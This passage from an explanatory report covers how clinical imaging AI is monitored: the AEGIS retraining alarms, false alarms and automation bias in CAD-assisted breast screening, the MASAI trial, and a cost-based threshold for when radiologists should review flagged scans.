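For the second question, a separate alarm can accompany any of these decisions. "Approve" with an alarm means the current model may be failing but a replacement is ready. "Reject" with an alarm is the worst case, because the current model is at risk and nothing can replace it. A single scale from good to bad would give "reject" both in this case and in the harmless one, where the new version is poor but the current model works well.

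The team created several of the sepsis problems to trigger particular decisions, so that test mainly shows that the rules work as intended. A second test used real brain MRI collections and a model that outlines tumors. Over 12 rounds of retraining, AEGIS approved five versions, rejected seven and raised three alarms.

The alarms in this second test are hard to trust. AEGIS raised one whenever a new version's Dice score on the latest batch of scans was lower than the previous version's score on the batch before. In round 3 the score fell from 0.748 to 0.745. With about 200 patients per batch and scores this variable, chance alone would typically shift the difference by about 0.03, ten times the observed fall. If nothing changed between rounds, the rule would raise a false alarm about half the time. The rule also scores the new version, although the alarm is supposed to concern the version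 in use.

In rounds 8 to 11, the new versions scored between 0.90 and 0.93 on the latest scans, but AEGIS rejected them because their scores on the fixed test set had dropped from 0.742 to between 0.706 and 0.723. This rule protects patients like those in the fixed set, but if a hospital's patients had changed permanently, it would keep blocking models that suit them better.

Afdideh and colleagues also tested the drift score on real intensive-care data from two hospitals. With 100 patients per batch, every batch from the second hospital scored higher than every batch from the first, an AUROC of 1.00, but none crossed the 0.30 limit. With 200 patients per batch, 11% crossed it, and with 500 all of them did, with no false alarms. No batch of any size reached 0.90, the drift level for an alarm, so drift alone would not have triggered an alarm after a move to a different hospital. The researchers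 call their thresholds illustrative and leave the real ones to a formal risk analysis for each product.

AEGIS doesn't approve anything by itself, as Newsbeast notes, and manufacturers still make the decisions under the existing rules. A hospital that buys a locked product can't retrain it, so it could directly use only the alarm. AEGIS also needs a batch of data to assess, and it gets none when a renamed series stops scans from reaching the algorithm. Mayo's staff dealt with their four problems by rewriting a routing rule, retiring a model, training a user and excluding oversized scans, but in each case they first had to find out what had gone wrong.

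## Breast-screening prompts: what false alarms do to readers

Mayo's team could take weeks to find the cause of a signal, but a radiologist takes about half a minute to read a screening mammogram and must deal with any software warnings in that time. Breast screening has used such warnings since the late 1990s, so there is a long record of how readers respond when most of them are false.

In breast screening, computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks possible cancers that a radiologist may have overlooked. Radiologists call these marks prompts. A monitor such as EMM checks another AI rather than a radiologist, but both kinds of software give a busy person who is usually right warnings that are usually wrong, so readers may well respond to a monitor's warnings as they do to prompts.

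### Thousands of false prompts for one extra cancer

CAD was meant to give the radiologist a second look:

1. The radiologist reads the mammogram unaided.
2. The software marks spots that resemble calcifications or masses.
3. The radiologist looks at each spot again and decides whether to recall the woman for more tests.

*Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* tested CAD on 120 cases, including 31 earlier mammograms of women whose cancer was found between screening rounds. The software placed 340 prompts, or 2.8 per case. It prompted 73 of the 89 cases without cancer and marked the cancer's location in 16 of the 31 with cancer. CAD raised the sensitivity of 19 radiologists from 32% to 42%. It also raised the share of cancer-free readings that ended in a recall from 17% to 24%, and all 19 radiologists recalled more often.

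The FDA approved computer-aided detection (CAD) for mammography in 1998, and Medicare increased its payments for it in 2002. By 2008, US radiologists were using CAD on 74% of Medicare screening mammograms. Two large studies linked mammograms from ordinary practice to cancer registries to measure its effect.

| | 1998–2002, before CAD | 1998–2002, after CAD | 2003–2009, without CAD | 2003–2009, with CAD |
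|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Women recalled per 1,000 | 101 | 132 | 91 | 87 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 4.15 | 4.20 | 4.1 | 4.1 |

The earlier figures come from the seven of 43 facilities in three states that adopted CAD during the study. Recalls rose by almost a third and biopsies by a fifth, while the number of cancers found hardly changed. The gain in sensitivity may be due to chance, because only 156 women with cancer had a mammogram read with CAD at these facilities.

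The researchers estimated that CAD led to 157 recalls and 15 biopsies for each additional cancer detected. They seem to have assumed that the uncertain gain in sensitivity was real, since dividing the 30 extra recalls per 1,000 women by the 0.19 extra cancers that gain would yield gives about 160. The raw detection rates in the table would give more than 600 recalls per additional cancer.

A follow-up study of 1.6 million mammograms from 90 centers found less harm. According to NEJM Clinician, the recall rate at centers that adopted CAD rose from 8.4% to 8.9%, and sensitivity did not change.

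The 2003–2009 study compared 495,818 digital mammograms read with CAD and 129,807 read without it, by 271 radiologists. The extra recalls seen in the earlier study had disappeared, and so had any sign of a benefit. Radiologists may have learned to dismiss the prompts, though the facilities and equipment also differed between the studies. Among the 107 radiologists who worked both ways, sensitivity was 89.6% without CAD and 83.3% with it. They may have used CAD on the harder cases, which weakens this comparison, but they may also have searched less carefully where the software had marked nothing.

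### What MASAI changed

Newer AI does better, at least as part of a redesigned screening program. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. Two radiologists read every mammogram in the group without AI. In the other group, the AI marked suspicious findings and gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it, according to Lund University.

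| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

An interval cancer is one that screening didn't find and a doctor diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of the last one. The ratio of interval cancer rates between the two groups was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial met its goal of showing that AI was at most 20% worse, but it did not show that AI prevents interval cancers.

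The difference in sensitivity is statistically significant, but it comes mostly from finding more cancers at screening. The published rates imply about 340 cancers found at screening and 82 interval cancers with AI, compared with about 260 and 93 without it. Screening with AI found nearly 80 more cancers, but there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other additional cancers might have surfaced at the next round, and some might never have caused harm.

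Unlike at the seven US facilities, specificity didn't fall in the MASAI trial, and radiologists did less work. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) cites the trial's earlier finding of a 44% reduction in screen reading. But MASAI changed the number of readers and gave them prompts at the same time, so it can't show whether the prompts alone helped.

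False alarms can also move to another stage of screening. In another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, AI replaced the second radiologist. This maintained cancer detection and halved the independent reads, according to *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, but 38% more cases went to arbitration, where radiologists settle disagreements between the two reads.

### When no prompt appears

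Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested how wrong AI advice affected ten readers from the NHS breast screening program, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed 60 mammograms without AI, and six weeks later assessed the same 60 with a commercial AI. The team picked many cases on which the AI was wrong.

| The AI's mistake | Measure | Without AI | With AI |
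|---|---|---|---|
| Missed cancer (14 cases) | Readers' median sensitivity | 71% | 39% |
| False prompt (14 cases) | Readers' median specificity | 21% | 39% |

The readers resisted false prompts but became much worse at finding the cancers that the AI had missed.

However, all ten readers used the AI in the second round, and both figures would have moved in the directions they did if the readers had just become less willing to recall anyone. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that the readers' gaze changed only on cases where the AI was wrong, which is some evidence against that explanation. But their gaze settled on the missed cancers 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47, which seems too small a change to explain a near-halving of sensitivity.

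The same change in attention can help when the AI is right. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists detected cancer more accurately with AI. They spent more time on suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast, which is efficient when the cancer is in a suspicious area but could lead them to miss one elsewhere.

Readers can therefore do worse on the cancers an AI misses and still do better overall. Suppose the AI misses 10 of 100 cancers and readers respond as Taib's did, finding about 4 of those 10 instead of 7. The AI makes up for this if it helps them find 3 or 4 more of the other 90. In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, readers also missed 70% of the findings the AI missed, yet their overall AUROC rose from 0.69 to 0.90. They would presumably have missed some of those findings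 without the AI.

Average accuracy can understate the risk because it counts every answer equally, even though a missed cancer matters more than a false alarm. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* measured a gain in accuracy of 13.4 percentage points on X-rays the AI got right and a loss of 4.8 points on those it got wrong. On these figures, the AI would have to be wrong about 74% of the time to lower average accuracy.

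Less experienced readers seem more likely to believe a false prompt. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a study in which nine readers assessed brain scans with and without false AI marks. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these cases as unremarkable without the marks and 23% with them. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both times.

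Experience gave less protection in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. They gave 27 radiologists suggested ratings on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion for mammograms, and said these came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, very experienced readers rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. A wrong rating isn't necessarily a missed cancer, and few hospitals would keep a product that was wrong 30% of the time.

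It's unclear how much of this is specific to machines. Roy and colleagues cite an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but some of it was labelled as coming from an AI. Wrong advice reduced accuracy whichever label it had. In the double-reading study that describes ScreenTrustCAD, the odds of a correct final decision after a wrong first read were about twice as high when that read came from an AI as when it came from a person. The second readers may have expected the AI to make mistakes.

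In an editorial that Hall quotes, Paola Clauser, a breast radiologist in Vienna, argues that trust built up over months could make a later failure harder to notice. She thinks even experienced radiologists might overlook a decline in the AI's performance after a software update, and she advises each hospital to test its AI regularly on its own cases.

### Showing confidence and error rates

Taib's readers saw a suspicion score with each prompt, and low scores may have helped them dismiss false prompts. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram with three prompts, scored at 35%, 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers marked a false finding on it without AI, and two did with AI. But scores don't help with false reassurance, because a cancer without a prompt has no score.

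Heatmaps, which color the areas that most influenced the AI, reduced automation bias among junior readers from 41.7% to 20.0% in a mammography experiment. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that, across all readers, about one in five manipulated cases still led to a biased decision.

A rise in a reader's confidence can be a warning sign. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked residents why they had changed an answer after seeing the AI's. They often said the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked when they changed their rating, but when they changed only their confidence, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than themselves.

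Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants acted as jurors in a case where an AI and a radiologist had both missed a brain bleed. Half sided with the patient, compared with a third of those who were also told what share of the AI's negative results were wrong. This is evidence about blame, and radiologists might respond quite differently to the same number while reading a scan.

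Michael Bernstein, who worked on the juror study, suggests having radiologists read each image before they see the AI's answer and again afterwards (interview in AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026)). This takes longer but gives the reader an opinion to defend. CAD was also supposed to be used this way, but its results in US practice were poor.

### Twenty flags a day

Suppose a hospital processes 300 scans a day and a monitor flags 6.5% of them, or about 20. If a quarter of the flags are correct, as in the worked example of a detector that gets 2% of scans wrong, radiologists find about 5 errors and 15 false alarms a day.

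At three minutes a flag, the reviews take an hour a day, or 12 minutes for each correct flag. After 20 working days, the radiologists have opened 400 flags and seen that the AI was right in 300 of them. If they respond by only glancing at each flag, and their chance of recognizing a real error falls from 80% to 40%, the 20 daily flags lead to 2 corrections instead of 4.

False reassurance can cancel out the monitor's remaining benefit. The detector makes about 6 errors a day, and the monitor flags an average of 4.8 of them. Figures from Taib's readers can illustrate the effect of the errors it doesn't flag. Those readers found 71% of the cancers the AI missed when they read on their own, and 39% when the AI had marked nothing.

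| | Flagged errors corrected | Unflagged errors corrected | Total per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 4.3 of 6 | 4.3 |
| Monitor, unflagged scans read as carefully as before | 3.8 of 4.8 | 0.9 of 1.2 | 4.7 |
| Monitor, unflagged scans read less carefully | 3.8 of 4.8 | 0.5 of 1.2 | 4.3 |

In the last row, the hospital spends an hour a day on flags and corrects no more errors than before. The percentages come from difficult mammograms, so a real monitor could do better or worse. The calculation still shows why a trial should count errors on both flagged and unflagged scans.

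### When a review is worth its cost

Whether to review a scan depends on four quantities:

- **p** is the chance that the AI's output for this scan is wrong.
- **s** is the chance that a review catches the error.
- **L** is the harm of an error that nobody catches.
- **c** is the cost of a review.

Without a review, the expected harm is p × L. With one, the hospital pays c, and the harm falls to p × (1 − s) × L. The review is worthwhile if

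c + p × (1 − s) × L < p × L,

which simplifies to

p × s × L > c, or p > c / (s × L).

If missing an error is 200 times as bad as doing a review (L = 200c), and a review catches 80% of errors, then a review is worthwhile when the chance of an error exceeds 1 / (0.8 × 200) = 0.625%, or one scan in 160. Flags can therefore be worth following even if nearly all of them are false alarms.

The detector's 2% error rate is above this threshold, so without a monitor every scan would qualify for review under the rule. With a monitor, only the flagged scans qualify, because the detector's error rate on the others is only 0.4%. Per 1,000 scans, reviewing everything costs 1,000c and prevents harm worth 3,200c. Reviewing only the 65 flagged scans costs 65c and prevents harm worth 2,560c, so its net benefit is about 300c higher.

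The rule applies to each scan's chance of error, not the average across all flags. Even if 25% of a hospital's flags are correct, reviewing the least suspicious ones could still waste time.

The value of s should count only errors that would otherwise have gone uncorrected, so it is easy to overstate. If radiologists correct 71% of the AI's errors during normal reading and 80% after a flag, the review adds 9 percentage points, and the threshold rises from 0.625% to about 5.6%. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* similarly argues that, for mammograms AI removes from the reading list, counting the cancers the AI missed is not enough, because a radiologist might have missed them too.

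Even on an optimistic view of its benefits, CAD found one extra cancer per 1,000 women and placed 2,000 to 4,000 false prompts. If each false prompt took only a three-second glance, radiologists would spend 1.7 to 3.3 hours per extra cancer, which most people would consider time well spent. The main burden came from false prompts that led to recalls and biopsies. A hospital that sets c for its own monitor should likewise include any extra scans as well as radiologists' time at the screen.

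### Emergency and outpatient thresholds

Harm and cost both depend on where the scan comes from. The values are made up, with s set to 0.8 and the cost of an ordinary review as the unit.

| Situation | Harm of a missed error | Cost of a review | Review if the chance of error exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency, quiet night | 1,000 | 1 | 0.125% |
| Emergency, long queue | 1,000 | 4 | 0.5% |
| Outpatient, another scan due soon | 50 | 1 | 2.5% |
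| Outpatient, no further scan planned | 400 | 1 | 0.31% |

A missed bleed in an emergency patient can cause harm within hours, particularly if a doctor gives a blood thinner. This is a reason to set a low threshold. But a review during a busy shift delays the next patient, who may also be bleeding, so the threshold should rise as the queue grows.

Outpatients don't necessarily need fewer reviews than emergency patients. If an outpatient's tumor is missed and no follow-up is planned, they may not have another scan until they have symptoms, while doctors keep watching an emergency patient and may repeat the scan.

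### Cutting false alarms without losing errors

**Graded flags** let the response depend on the risk. Imaging Technology News (2025) reports on a study of an AI that sorted digital mammograms into risk categories. Counting only elevated risk as positive gave a sensitivity of 74.4% and a recall rate of 14.0%. Adding intermediate risk raised these to 94.0% and 41.8%. Assuming 5 cancers per 1,000 women, the categories work out like this:

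| Category | Women per 1,000 | Cancers | Chance of cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elevated | 140 | 3.7 | 1 in 38 |
| Intermediate | 278 | 1.0 | 1 in 284 |
| All others | 582 | 0.3 | 1 in about 1,900 |

A single alarm for the top two groups would treat a 1-in-38 risk and a 1-in-284 risk alike. With separate alert levels, a hospital could send the elevated group to a second reader and give the intermediate group a less prominent mark. Ignoring the intermediate group would leave out about a fifth of the cancers that the AI could flag.

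The MASAI trial is the best evidence for graded prompts. It used risk scores to decide whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram, which reduced the reading workload without increasing interval cancers beyond the trial's non-inferiority margin. The trial tested a graded response by the screening service, but it did not test whether a radiologist responds sensibly to a yellow or red mark.

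Separate thresholds for positive and negative outputs make sense because the two kinds of error do different amounts of harm. If a missed bleed is 200 times as bad as a review and a false report of a bleed is 20 times as bad, the thresholds are 0.625% and 6.25%. On harm alone, flags on negative answers should be easier to trigger, but EMM makes them harder to trigger.

Taib's team advises vendors to concentrate on reducing missed cancers, because human readers may dismiss false prompts. They add that vendors should do this without increasing the number of prompts, since median reading time rose from 25 seconds with no prompts to 34 seconds with four or more. The aneurysm study suggests that a threshold suited to experienced readers may produce too many believable false alarms for a trainee.

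**Batching** collects low-urgency flags for one session instead of interrupting the radiologist for each. It can reduce the time spent on each false alarm, though not the number of false alarms. Suppose a review takes three minutes and returning to the interrupted scan takes another two. Twenty separate interruptions would take 100 minutes a day, and one batch of 20 would take about 62. In the threshold rule, that reduces c by nearly 40% and makes slightly less suspicious scans worth reviewing.

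Neither MASAI nor the reader experiments here tested batching, so these savings are hypothetical. A radiologist who opens 20 flags in a row and finds 15 false alarms might start to dismiss them faster than one who sees them spread over the day. Batching suits only errors that can wait, such as a doubtful organ measurement before a routine appointment, so a flag for a possible missed bleed should still interrupt the radiologist.
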